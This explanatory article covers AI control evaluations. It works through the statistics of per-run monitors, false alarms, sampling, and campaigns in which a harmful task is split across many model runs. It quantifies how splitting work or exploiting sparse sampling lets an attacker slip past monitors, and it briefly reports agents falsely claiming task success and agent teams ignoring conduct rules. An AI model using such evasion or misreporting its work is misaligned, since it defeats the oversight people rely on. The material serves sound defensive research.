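# Measuring AI safety when a harmful task is spread across many model runs

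## What does a control evaluation measure, and why does the number of runs matter?

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would hold if the system were trying to defeat them. Such evaluations are part of a field called AI control. *LLM Wardens* (2026), a study of AI systems that warn users about manipulation, describes the field as the part of AI safety research that develops protocols for dealing with possibly misaligned AIs, that is, AIs whose aims may differ from those of the people who run them. Researchers in this field do not assume that training has made a model trustworthy. They ask how much harm the model could do under supervision, and how often the supervision would detect it.

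The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) lists several points at which an AI system can be supervised: its hardware, the user's interactions with it, its inputs and outputs, its internal computations and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). When something looks wrong, the organisation running the system can log it, filter the content, flag the activity or shut the system down. A common safeguard in control research is a monitor, which is a person, a program or, very often, a second model that reads what the first model did and scores how suspicious it is.

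Agents produce much of what monitors read today. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe an agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, observe the outcome and repeat. A run is one continuous piece of an agent's work, with its own context (the text available to the model) and its own record. An instance is one running copy of a model. Many instances can share the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves), but each acts as a separate agent because it has its own context.

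### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Suppose a software company uses a monitor to score 1,000 coding runs that it knows to be harmless, such as bug fixes, tests and small features. The scores vary, since a run that edits a password file for good reasons may look more suspicious than one that corrects a spelling mistake. The company sets the threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a run, between the tenth-highest and eleventh-highest scores, so the monitor flags 10 of the 1,000 runs. Its per-run false-alarm rate, the share of harmless runs it flags, is 1%.

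Next the company gives the monitor 100 runs in which a model did something harmful, keeping the threshold the same. If the monitor flags 37 of them, its per-run detection rate is 37%. That rate depends on the threshold as much as on the monitor. If the company lowers the threshold until the monitor flags 50 of the harmless runs, the monitor might catch 64 of the harmful ones. If the company raises it until the monitor flags only one harmless run, the monitor might catch 14. (These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with harmless and harmful scores that form two bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart.) A detection rate means very little without a false-alarm rate, because a monitor could detect every harmful run simply by flagging every run.

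Teams usually fix the false-alarm rate first, because someone has to deal with the flags. Reid and colleagues note that reviewers who face a steady stream of approval requests tire and start approving by reflex. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the AI developer Anthropic searched that many past records for models that had reached the open internet, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 1.9%, for closer review. The search was for one kind of incident and the 1.9% is not a false-alarm rate, but on the same volume a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 4.8 million flags.

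This problem gets worse when harmful runs are rare. If one run in 100,000 is harmful, the monitor in the example raises about 1,000 false flags for each harmful run and still misses 63% of the harmful runs.

### One team attacks, the other guards

Harmful runs are rare in ordinary use, so a control evaluation has to produce them deliberately. The textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes this as a game between two teams. The red team writes attack strategies and builds substitute models that try to cause an unacceptable outcome. These models stand in for a scheming AI, one that hides an aim of its own. The blue team builds the safeguards, which may include monitoring systems, input filters and human audits. In the textbook's toy example, the blue team has a set of programming problems that it may solve with help from an untrusted model, GPT-4. Nobody can directly answer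 whether this AI would be safe if it were scheming, so the game measures whether the red team can build a model that gets past the safeguards.

A control evaluation measures a monitor's detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 37% detection with 1% false alarms. The detection rate estimates how often the monitor would catch a model that attempted harm, not how likely a model is to attempt it. It also depends on the red team, since a more skilful one might have evaded the same monitor more often.

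A less obvious condition is the unit of counting. In the usual test, the attacking model does all of its harmful work in one run, and the monitor reads the whole run. This is practical because a single run has a clear label, harmful or harmless, and repeating it a few hundred times is affordable. Tests with many interacting agents are much harder to build. Reid and colleagues point out that the number of possible states multiplies with each added agent, that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and that even the boundary of the system under test is difficult to draw. Developers have mostly not attempted such tests. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) found only two exceptions in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's testing. These were a set of basic multi-agent capability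 tests for Anthropic's Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena.

### How agents are deployed now

A single run represented deployment well when one user sent one request to one model, but it does so less well now. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, cite systems of cooperating agents in research tools, software engineering, data analytics and customer service, where operators want parallel work, specialisation or the ability to process more text than fits in one context. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, add that developers now use their own unreleased models throughout the organisation, including to build new models and automate safety checks.

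Reid and colleagues, however, consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups and concluded that as of mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Organisations had several agents, but these mostly worked separately. The main exception was coding, where commercial products start a group of worker agents and give each one part of the job.

The disagreement matters less for measurement than it might seem, because harm can be spread over many runs without a designed network of agents. It requires only many runs, and those already exist. The coding products also show how hard it has become to define a single unit of work. One request from a programmer may start ten workers, each with its own context and record, and a monitor that reads records one at a time would count that work as at least ten runs. Reid and colleagues point out that human overseers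 may therefore have a legible log of every step but no single record that shows the whole picture.

### Campaigns

A campaign is the full set of runs that together serve one harmful aim. The aim may be the model's own or that of a person using the model as a tool. Control evaluations mainly address a model's own aims, and fraud departments mainly deal with people's aims, but the counting problem is the same in both cases.

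The work of a campaign may be spread across many instances running at the same time, or across runs that are days or weeks apart. It may also be spread across accounts or tasks, in which case the runs are recorded under different customers or projects. A campaign can combine these methods.

A per-run monitor scores each run alone, so it cannot represent any of this. To judge a whole campaign, an overseer also needs linking and pooling. Linking means working out which runs belong together, for example by account, operator, timing or content. Pooling means combining the scores of several runs into one judgement. Casper and colleagues note that monitoring users is difficult partly because a user can have several accounts. Their research priorities for cyber security include monitoring groups of deployed agents so that defenders can detect coordinated misuse and shut it down.

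Anderson reports that researchers have found that monitoring agents one at a time fails when a harmful task is divided among them. As far as Anderson knows, all current monitoring protocols monitor agents one at a time.

More runs do not necessarily favour the attacker, because each one gives the monitor another chance to raise a flag. But each run may contain only a fraction of the evidence that a single attacking run would, and harmless work also comes in large groups of runs, which produce their own false alarms. A detection rate of 37% per run could therefore correspond to a much higher or much lower rate per campaign.

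### Why safe agents need not make a safe group

The difficulty with campaigns is a special case of a more general problem that computer scientists knew about well before language models existed. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, cite McCullough's result from computer security that connecting two systems, both judged secure, can produce a combined system that is not. They argue that AI agents may likewise behave unsafely as a group even if each could be proved safe on its own.

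*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) contains a formal proof with a very small counterexample. In a payment system where moving money requires both an order and an approval, one agent might be able to write orders and another to approve them. Checking each agent separately will correctly show that neither can move money alone, but together they can. The proof needs just three capabilities (here ordering, approving and paying) and one rule by which two of them jointly unlock the third. A diagram that has only arrows from one single capability to another cannot express this rule, so an analyst who uses such diagrams will miss the danger. Human organisations have long used the same fact for protection by making sure that nobody can both initiate and approve a large payment, which works as long as the two people involved do not collude.

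These proofs show that checking the parts can never guarantee the safety of the whole, but they don't show how often the whole goes wrong. Franco and Gershenson also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent with access to a general-purpose computer, whether it will run a given dangerous program. If memory and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable but remains intractable. These results undermine hopes of certifying safety. They do less damage to monitoring, which can be useful without certainty if its error rates are known and refer to the right thing.

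Shen and colleagues tested actual models by giving the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents built on the same model. Ten were consultancy assignments modelled on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. The other two were software projects, one of them a policy for treating possible sepsis patients at low cost. The teams did better on the business goals but followed the model developer's published rules of conduct less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a seven-point scale of adherence to those rules. Part of this difference arose because single agents refused outright more often, but 2.27 points remained after the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams found the same gap in a sample of 74.

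Shen and colleagues designed the tasks so that profit and good conduct would conflict, and they claim only that realistic scenarios of this kind exist, not that every model shows the gap. In the transcripts, agents given a narrow sub-problem focused on it and lost sight of the constraints on the whole task, though nobody had instructed them to hide anything. This is relevant to campaigns because if agents can lose sight of ethical constraints when a team divides a task in good faith, a monitor that sees one part at a time may have little evidence of harm when someone divides a task to avoid detection.

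Anderson claims that a group may lack properties that all its members have, such as being easy to monitor, and may have properties that none of them has, such as a dangerous capability. Casper and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which do not behave quite like humans. Reid and colleagues conclude that one should test the system rather than its components. For a control evaluation, the system includes the monitor and every run that a campaign might use.

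How far a per-run figure misleads is largely a statistical question. Detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, was developed for such questions. Evidence on whether harm visible only across many runs occurs in practice has to come from documented incidents and from what developers disclose about their own systems. Banks and online platforms have long had to find activity that someone has split into pieces too small to attract attention, and their experience shows the drawbacks of linking and pooling those pieces at scale. A catalogue of attacks would add little, because the problem is what the test counts.

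## How does the safety figure change when it is counted per campaign?

Suppose a campaign consists of m runs, and a per-run monitor has probability d of flagging each one. It misses any single run with probability 1 − d. If the misses are independent, so that missing one run makes the monitor neither more nor less likely to miss the next, it misses all m runs with probability (1 − d)^m. The probability that it flags at least one run is therefore:

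1 − (1 − d)^m

This is the per-campaign detection rate if one flag is enough to count the campaign as detected. It assumes that runs are flagged independently, which is a strong assumption when they all come from the same model, but it gives a baseline. A monitor that pooled scores across runs would need a different calculation.

### Dividing the work can raise or lower detection

Splitting a harmful task across several runs can raise or lower the chance that a monitor detects the attacker, depending on how often it flags the smaller runs. For example, a monitor might flag a task 60% of the time when it is done in a single run. If an attacker splits the task into ten smaller runs and the monitor flags each one 5% of the time, it misses all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. It then detects only about 40% of such campaigns, so splitting the task helps the attacker. If the monitor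 flags each small run 10% of the time, it detects about 65% of the campaigns, and the attacker would have done better with a single run.

The break-even point is the per-run detection rate at which dividing the task makes no difference. Here it is 1 − 0.4^(1/10), or about 8.8%. This is higher than 6%, a tenth of 60%, because the monitor flags some campaigns more than once, and the extra flags do not add to the number of campaigns detected. At 6% per run, the campaign rate is only 46%. If the per-run detection rate falls in proportion to the size of each run, dividing the task more finely lowers the campaign rate towards 45% but no further. The attacker can get below that only if the per-run detection rate falls faster than the size of the runs.

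Thresholds can have this effect. The software company's monitor flagged 37% of harmful runs when their scores were centred two standard deviations above the harmless ones. If a campaign consists of ten small runs, each shifted by only a tenth of that distance, the same threshold flags each run about 1.7% of the time, less than a twentieth of the original rate, and detects about 16% of the campaigns. To keep the campaign rate at 37%, each small run would have to retain nearly a third of the original distance. The campaign rate therefore depends more on how much suspicious content remains in each piece than on the number of pieces, and a test that uses only whole attacks doesn't measure how much remains.

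The pieces are also unlikely to be equally suspicious. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the general form of the formula, which multiplies together a separate miss probability for each item, to study the chance that at least one of many queries draws a dangerous output from a model. They point out that low probabilities can compound at the scale of a deployment. For the same average rate, a monitor detects more campaigns when the rates are unequal. If nine runs have a 1% chance of a flag and one has a 41% chance, the average is still 5%, but the monitor detects 46% of such campaigns instead of 40%. If one incriminating step cannot be divided and the run that contains it keeps its 60% rate, the nine extra runs raise the total to about 63%.

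A flag may also come too late. If each of ten consecutive runs has a 10% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is 65% over the whole campaign but 41% in the first five runs. If the damage happens in the final run, a flag must come in the first nine to give any warning, and the chance of that is 61%.

### Harmless groups of runs produce more false alarms

If a programmer's request starts 25 workers and the monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate per run, the chance of at least one false flag on that request is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%. The same formula appears in *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a 2022 note by NIST, the US standards agency, on searching a database of faces, where each stored face is another chance for a false match. When the false-alarm rate per comparison is far below 1/N, where N is the number of stored faces, the rate per search is roughly N times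 the rate per comparison. This approximation gives 25% for the programmer's request, which is slightly too high. NIST also warns that the formula fails for a significant minority of search algorithms, some of which adjust their scores so that a larger database does not produce more false matches.

Data from medical screening can be used to check the formula. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analysed nearly three million mammograms from about 900,000 women. Among annual digital mammograms, 8.2% led to a false recall, in which the radiologist called the woman back but no cancer was diagnosed within a year. At that rate, the formula predicts that 57.5% of women would have at least one false recall in ten annual examinations, and the researchers estimated 56.3%. For women screened every two years, the rate per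 examination was slightly higher, at 9.5%, but their estimated chance of at least one false recall in ten years was only 38.1% because they had five examinations instead of ten.

Women in these data had an average of 3.3 examinations, so the ten-year figures come from a statistical model, not from following every woman for a decade. False recalls were also much more common in some groups, such as women with denser breast tissue. Even so, the simple formula came within about two percentage points of the ten-year figures.

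Because false alarms accumulate across runs, a campaign detection rate can be high even when the monitor can't recognize the attack. If an attacker divides a task so finely that every run looks exactly like ordinary work, the monitor still flags 1% of those runs by accident. Across 92 runs, it has a 60% chance of flagging at least one, the same as the detection rate for the undivided attack. But it flags harmless groups of 92 runs just as often, so the flag is no evidence of harm.

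The table shows how the figures change with the number of runs, assuming independence.

| Runs in the group | Per-run detection rate needed to match 60% for a single run | Harmless groups flagged at a 1% per-run false-alarm rate | Per-run false-alarm rate that keeps harmless groups at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.8% | 2.0% | 0.50% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 4.9% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 9.6% | 0.10% |
| 25 | 3.6% | 22.2% | 0.04% |
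| 100 | 0.9% | 63.4% | 0.01% |

The last column shows what it takes to keep false alarms per group constant. For groups of 25, the company has to raise the threshold until the monitor flags only one harmless run in 2,500. In the bell-curve example, this stricter threshold reduces detection of the simplest attack, a single undivided harmful run, from 37% to about 9%.

### Comparing two monitors

Suppose one developer's monitor detects 40% of ten-run campaigns and flags 1% of harmless runs, while a second developer's monitor detects 30% of campaigns and flags 1% of harmless ten-run groups. Both developers could report a 1% false alarm rate, but the first monitor flags 9.6% of harmless groups, so its higher detection rate doesn't show that it is better.

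A fair comparison gives both monitors the same false-alarm rate for the same unit. To bring the first monitor down to 1% per group, its developer has to raise the threshold until it flags only about one harmless run in 1,000. If its scores follow the bell curves used above, its campaign detection rate then falls from 40% to about 8%. The second monitor detects 30%, so it is much better, but readers could not tell this from the published figures. The groups must also be the same size, because a 1% false-alarm rate for ten-run groups is a very different standard from 1% for 100-run groups.

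When reviewers have limited time, researchers sometimes fix the share of all runs that a monitor may flag, instead of its false-alarm rate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares two ways of finding false successes, where an agent reports finishing a task that it has not finished. Both methods flagged single runs and could flag the same share of them. When that share was 10%, a simple classifier based on word statistics found 72% of the false successes, and the best language-model judge found 13%. At 5%, the figures were 51% and 6%. Flagging runs at random would find about 10% and 5% of the false successes, so the judge was barely better than chance.

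### When the monitor reads only some of the runs

So far the monitor has read everything. If it reads a random share s of the runs, it can flag a harmful run only when that run is in the sample, so the chance of a flag is s times d. The per-campaign detection rate becomes:

1 − (1 − s × d)^m

In the earlier example of ten runs, the monitor flags each run 10% of the time when it reads it. If it reads only a quarter of all runs, the effective rate is 2.5% per run, and campaign detection drops from 65% to 22%. Detection of the single large run drops from 60% to 15%, a slightly larger drop in proportion, and the break-even point for ten runs falls from 8.8% to 6.4%.

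The formula applies only when the monitor selects runs one by one. If it selects whole accounts and reads every run in them, a campaign inside one account has a detection rate of s times the full campaign rate, or about 16% in this example. That is lower than 22%, although an overseer who reads the whole account has a better chance of understanding what the runs were for.

Developers sample some of the traffic they monitor. Anthropic, for example, runs two monitors over records of its internal use, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ai.rud.is' commentary on the developer's own report. The first covers all extended-thinking outputs from common agent software and 5% of other such outputs that involve tools. The second covers 25% of the consequential tool calls made by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools and about 0.02% of the rest.

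These percentages limit the chance of detecting a campaign, however good the monitor is. If the evidence of a campaign lies in ten separate pieces of traffic, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is 94% at a 25% sampling rate, 40% at 5%, 2% at 0.2% and 0.2% at 0.02%. At 0.2%, even a perfect monitor would need 347 incriminating pieces to have an even chance of seeing one. The sampling rates apply to individual outputs and tool calls, not whole runs. A long run contains many of both, so the monitor is more likely to read some part of it than the sampling rate suggests, but that part may be harmless.

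Human review can reduce the effective rate further, because each stage of review multiplies d by another fraction. ai.rud.is reports that a second stage at Anthropic filters out false positives and passes about 50 runs a week to researchers. If reviewers recognise a flagged fragment as harmful only half the time, a 10% chance of a flag per run becomes a 5% chance of recognition, and the share of ten-run campaigns that anyone recognises falls from 65% to 40%. This is a serious concern with fragments, since a reviewer who opens one harmless-looking piece may reasonably close the case.

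### Rare campaigns disappear among false flags

Even with a good per-campaign detection rate, most of a monitor's flags can be false if harmful campaigns are rare. The fraction of flags that are true depends on the base rate, which is the share of all groups of runs that are harmful campaigns. Suppose that share is one in 100,000, as it was for single runs in the software company's case, and the monitor detects 40% of harmful campaigns and falsely flags 1% of harmless groups. Then only about one flag in 2,500 would be true, and a team that investigated 50 flagged groups a week would find a real campaign about once a year.

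Raising the detection rate from 40% to 65% barely helps, increasing the share of flags that are true from one in 2,500 to about one in 1,500. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead increases it to one in 250. If the 1% false-alarm rate applies to single runs and each group contains 25 runs, the monitor flags 22% of harmless groups, and fewer than one flag in 55,000 is true.

Computer security has faced this problem for decades, and the classic statement of it is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson considers a small installation with a few dozen users, which produces a million log records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, and treats every ten records as one event, so two events in 100,000 are intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the security officer receives 100 false alarms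 a day, and only about 2% of alarms are true even if the system detects every intrusion. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 and a more realistic 70% detection rate, 58% of alarms are true.

Axelsson considered even that figure uncomfortable. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. The paper concludes that such systems are limited by their ability to suppress false alarms, not to recognise intrusions. Axelsson found that several published detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and 1,000 times higher than the required one in 100,000, though a few came close. The paper acknowledges that its assumed number of intrusions was a guess, but a smaller number would have made the requirement stricter.

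The calculation also depends on treating ten records as one event. Axelsson admits to having "somewhat skirted the issue" of how much data a system should examine before it counts as having missed an intrusion, and suggests different units for different detectors and kinds of intrusion. For campaigns, the choice is between counting individual runs and counting groups of runs.

Tests can hide the base-rate problem because they contain far more harmful runs than ordinary use does. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 97% to 99% of a failure detector's flags were correct at a threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate. But 144 of the 165 test runs (87%) were failures, and the paper warns that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates. If 1% of runs failed, only about 9% of the flags from a detector with the same false-alarm rate would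 be correct, even if it caught every failure.

The base rate varies greatly with the kind of behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. If a monitor caught 40% of faults that common and wrongly flagged 1% of the other sessions, nearly half of its flags would be correct. If the behaviour occurred only once in 100,000 cases, 0.04% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. A monitor's good record on everyday faults is therefore weak evidence that its flags would be useful against rare campaigns.

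Flags can be false even when a classifier raises very few of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological safeguards did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic later searched the retained transcripts with another classifier. Excluding deliberate safety testing, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and ai.rud.is reports that the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in any of them. The flags alone do not show whether there was no misuse or the classifier missed it.

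*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when hackers are a tiny share of users, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies", which are rules for how to respond to signals. Another option is to change who is monitored. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, about proposals to scan private messages for child abuse material, observes that the choice between scanning a targeted population and scanning everyone determines the base rate. If an overseer could search only a tenth of all groups of runs without losing any harmful campaigns, false flags would fall by a factor of ten and true flags would stay the same. The gain would disappear once attackers learned which tenth was searched and moved their work elsewhere.

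## How much can be recovered by combining weak signals?

A per-run monitor flags a run only if its score reaches a threshold. It treats a run that scores just below the threshold the same as one that looks entirely innocent, even if it is the twentieth such run from the same account. Pooling combines the scores themselves, so weak evidence from many runs can add up. How much this helps depends mostly on whether the overseer knows which runs belong together.

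### Linked runs

Suppose the scores of harmless runs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the scores of harmful runs follow the same curve shifted up by 0.5. This signal is weak, since a harmful run outscores a random harmless one only 64% of the time, and a threshold that flags 1% of harmless runs flags only 3.4% of harmful ones. A campaign consists of 25 runs from one account, with independent scores, and the overseer will accept false flags on 1% of harmless groups of 25.

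The simplest rule flags the group if any single score exceeds a threshold. Because false alarms accumulate over the group, this threshold has to be strict. For 99% of harmless groups to stay below it, each harmless run must stay below it with probability 0.99^(1/25), or 99.96%, which puts the threshold at 3.35. A harmful run has to land 2.85 above its own mean to get there, and the chance of that is about 0.22%. The chance that at least one of the 25 runs does so is:

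1 − (1 − 0.0022)^25 ≈ 5%

The overseer could add up the scores instead. The sum of 25 independent scores has variance 25, so dividing it by 5, the square root of 25, brings the variance back to 1. This standardised sum exceeds 2.33 for 1% of harmless groups, so 2.33 is the threshold. In a campaign, the 25 shifts of 0.5 add up to 12.5, and dividing by 5 gives 2.5. The campaign's standardised sum therefore follows a bell curve centred on 2.5, slightly above the threshold, and exceeds it about 57% of the time.

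Detection rises from 5% to 57% with the same monitor, the same runs and the same false-alarm rate per group. It rises because the total shift grows in proportion to the number of runs, m, while the random variation in the sum grows only with the square root of m. The standardised sum for m harmful runs has a shift of 0.5 × √m, so 53 runs would bring detection to 90%. Halving the shift per run would quadruple the number of runs needed for the same result.

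Statisticians call this Stouffer's method. According to *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007), it comes from a 1949 footnote in which Stouffer and colleagues added three such scores and divided by √3. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, show that no other rule has a higher detection rate at the same false-alarm rate when the scores are normal and all shifted by the same amount. This is because the best possible test uses the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses, which in this case depends only on the sum of the scores.

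The sum loses its advantage when the evidence is concentrated in a few runs. If one of the 25 runs had a shift of 4 and the other 24 had none, the standardised sum would move by only 0.8. It would detect about 6% of campaigns, while the single-score rule would detect about 74%. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy compared six ways of combining tests in 100,000 simulations and found that the best method in one setting could do very badly in another. They also give a weighted version of the sum for when some scores are more informative than others. An overseer who knew that runs with access to customer data usually reveal more could give those runs more weight.

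Pooling can't fully undo the effect of dividing a task. If an attacker divides the software company's harmful run, with its shift of 2, into ten runs with a shift of 0.2 each, the standardised sum has a shift of only 0.63, and detection falls from 37% to about 4.5%. The total amount of suspicious content is the same, but each extra run adds random variation. A per-run monitor that also flagged 1% of harmless groups would detect even less, about 2%.

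### The same runs without links

Now suppose that the 25 harmful runs come from 25 different accounts and are mixed with 2,475 harmless ones. The overseer doesn't know which runs belong together, so it has to sum over all 2,500. The harmful runs still add 12.5 to the sum, but its standard deviation is now √2,500, or 50. The shift is therefore only 12.5 / 50 = 0.25 standard deviations, which gives a detection rate of about 2%, barely above the 1% false-alarm rate.

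Imperfect linking falls between these cases. The table shows what happens when the overseer finds all 25 harmful runs but groups them with harmless ones. The false-alarm rate is 1% per group throughout.

| Runs in the group | Harmful runs among them | Shift of the standardised sum | Detection by the sum | Detection by any single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 2.50 | 57% | 5% |
| 50 | 25 | 1.77 | 29% | 3% |
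| 100 | 25 | 1.25 | 14% | 2% |
| 250 | 25 | 0.79 | 6% | 2% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 0.25 | 2% | 1% |

Missing some of the harmful runs also lowers the detection rate. If the overseer links only nine of the 25, and no harmless runs, the standardised sum shifts by 1.5 and the detection rate is about 20%.

Comparing 57% with 2% somewhat overstates the benefit of linking, because the false-alarm rates refer to groups of different sizes. If the 2,500 runs form 100 linked groups and the overseer tests each group at 1%, it will flag about one harmless group. Keeping the chance of any false flag among all 2,500 runs at 1% requires a much stricter threshold of 3.72 for each group. Detection of the campaign then drops to about 11%, which is still several times better than 2%.

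An overseer who can't link runs to each other can't find a campaign by searching for the most suspicious set of 25 runs. There are so many possible sets that some will look far more suspicious than a real campaign by chance alone. The 25 highest scores among 2,500 harmless runs average about 2.7, which gives them a standardised sum of about 13, compared with about 2.5 for a real campaign.

Cleverer methods can't do much better in this example without knowing which runs are linked, because the links carry most of the information. If the harmful runs could be any 25 of the 2,500, the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the scores are with a campaign than without one) has a variance of about 0.073 when there is no campaign. By a standard inequality, a test that uses only these scores and has a 1% false-alarm rate can then detect at most 1% + √(0.073 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.7%, of such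 campaigns.

### Higher criticism

Unlinked signals are easier to find when each one is somewhat stronger. Higher criticism looks for an excess of fairly high scores, without requiring any one of them to be extreme. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea and its name to students at Princeton in 1976. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) retells his story of a psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, which is fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance.

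Tukey proposed testing the whole collection by comparing the number of significant results with the number expected by chance:

√N × (fraction significant − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

Here N is the number of tests. The score measures the excess in standard deviations, and Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more would be meaningful. The psychologist's score is about −0.4, and reaching 2 would have taken 20 significant results.

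Donoho and Jin extended this from one significance level to many. For monitoring, the calculation would go as follows. The overseer gives each run a p-value, which is the share of harmless runs that score at least as high, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. If there is no campaign, about a fraction p of the runs should have a p-value of p or less. For the i-th smallest p-value, p(i), the overseer calculates:

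√N × (i/N − p(i)) / √(p(i) × (1 − p(i)))

The higher criticism score is the largest of these values, usually taken over the smaller half of the p-values. In effect, the overseer tries every threshold, counts the runs above it and keeps the threshold where that count most exceeds the number expected by chance.

Trying many thresholds creates more opportunities for false alarms, so the alarm level has to be higher than Tukey's 2. In simulations reported in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), a 1% false-alarm rate required a level of about 10, mostly because the smallest p-value can produce a huge score by chance. Ignoring p-values below 1/N lowered the required level to about 4, and that level hardly changed between 1,000 and 125,000 tests.

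The best threshold is also higher than the typical score of a harmful run. If harmful runs have a shift of 1.2, their scores are most common around 1.2, but so many harmless runs score that high that the harmful ones are hard to detect. For weak signals in a very large collection, Donoho and Jin show that the excess of high scores is clearest at about twice the shift, which is 2.4 here. Few harmful runs score that high, but harmless runs become rare even faster as the threshold rises.

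One motivating example for higher criticism is the early detection of a biological attack. In the first days, only a few districts would have slightly raised rates of a symptom, nobody would know in advance which districts, and waiting for an unmistakable rise in one of them would waste time. A harmful campaign whose runs have not been linked has the same structure. But higher criticism tests only whether the collection contains harmful runs, and does not identify them. An alarm over a million runs would justify a wider investigation or tighter limits on what runs may do, but not closing any particular account.

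### The detection boundary

How strong the signals must be depends on how rare they are. Suppose there are n runs, of which a fraction n^(−β) are harmful. With a million runs, β = 0.5 means 1,000 harmful runs, and β close to 1 means only a few. Harmful scores have a shift of √(2r log n), where log is the natural logarithm and r measures the strength of the signal. The detection boundary gives the smallest r that any test can detect when n is very large:

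- r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Above this boundary, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of the best test both approach zero as n grows. Below it, the two rates add up to nearly 1, which is no better than flagging at random. Ingster derived the boundary for a test that is given β and r in advance. Donoho and Jin later proved that higher criticism reaches the same boundary without using either value.

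Counting the runs above one threshold shows where the formula comes from. If the threshold is √(2q log n), roughly n^(1−q) harmless runs exceed it, and that count varies randomly by about its square root, n^((1−q)/2). Of the n^(1−β) harmful runs, a fraction of about n^(−(√q − √r)²) exceed it. They are detectable if their number grows faster than the random variation. The best choice is q = 4r, which puts the threshold at twice the shift and makes the harmful runs detectable whenever r is greater than β − 1/2. When r is above 1/4, however, 4r is greater than 1, and hardly any run scores that high. The best choice is then q = 1, which puts the threshold at roughly the highest score that harmless runs reach by chance and gives the other half of the formula.

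A rule that looks only at the largest score always uses q = 1. It corresponds to a per-run threshold strict enough to keep false alarms rare across the whole collection. Its boundary is (1 − √(1 − β))² for every β, so it matches higher criticism when harmful runs are very rare and does worse when they are more common.

With n = 1,000,000 and β = 0.55, about 500 runs are harmful. The boundary for higher criticism is r = 0.05. Since 2 log n is 27.6, the shift needed is √(0.05 × 27.6), or about 1.2. For a test that uses only the largest score, the boundary is r = (1 − √0.45)², or 0.108, and the shift needed is about 1.7. The table gives the same calculation for rarer signals.

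| Harmful runs in a million | β | Shift needed for higher criticism | Shift needed for the largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 126 | 0.65 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Higher criticism therefore helps most with campaigns of several hundred runs or more in a collection of this size. Even for those campaigns, it recovers far less of the signal than linking the runs would. If the overseer could link the 501 harmful runs and add up their scores, they would detect a shift of only 0.2 per run about 98% of the time, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

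The theory describes what happens as n grows without limit, and real collections can be too small for it to apply. Donoho and Jin calculated the expected excess for a signal with r = 0.05 and β = 0.5, which is in theory detectable because it is above the boundary. With a million observations, the excess was 1.64 standard deviations, below the theoretical alarm level of 2.29. With ten billion, it was 2.29, still below the alarm level of 2.50. In a simulation with a stronger signal, where 1,000 of a million scores were shifted by about 2, higher criticism separated data with the signal from pure noise well.

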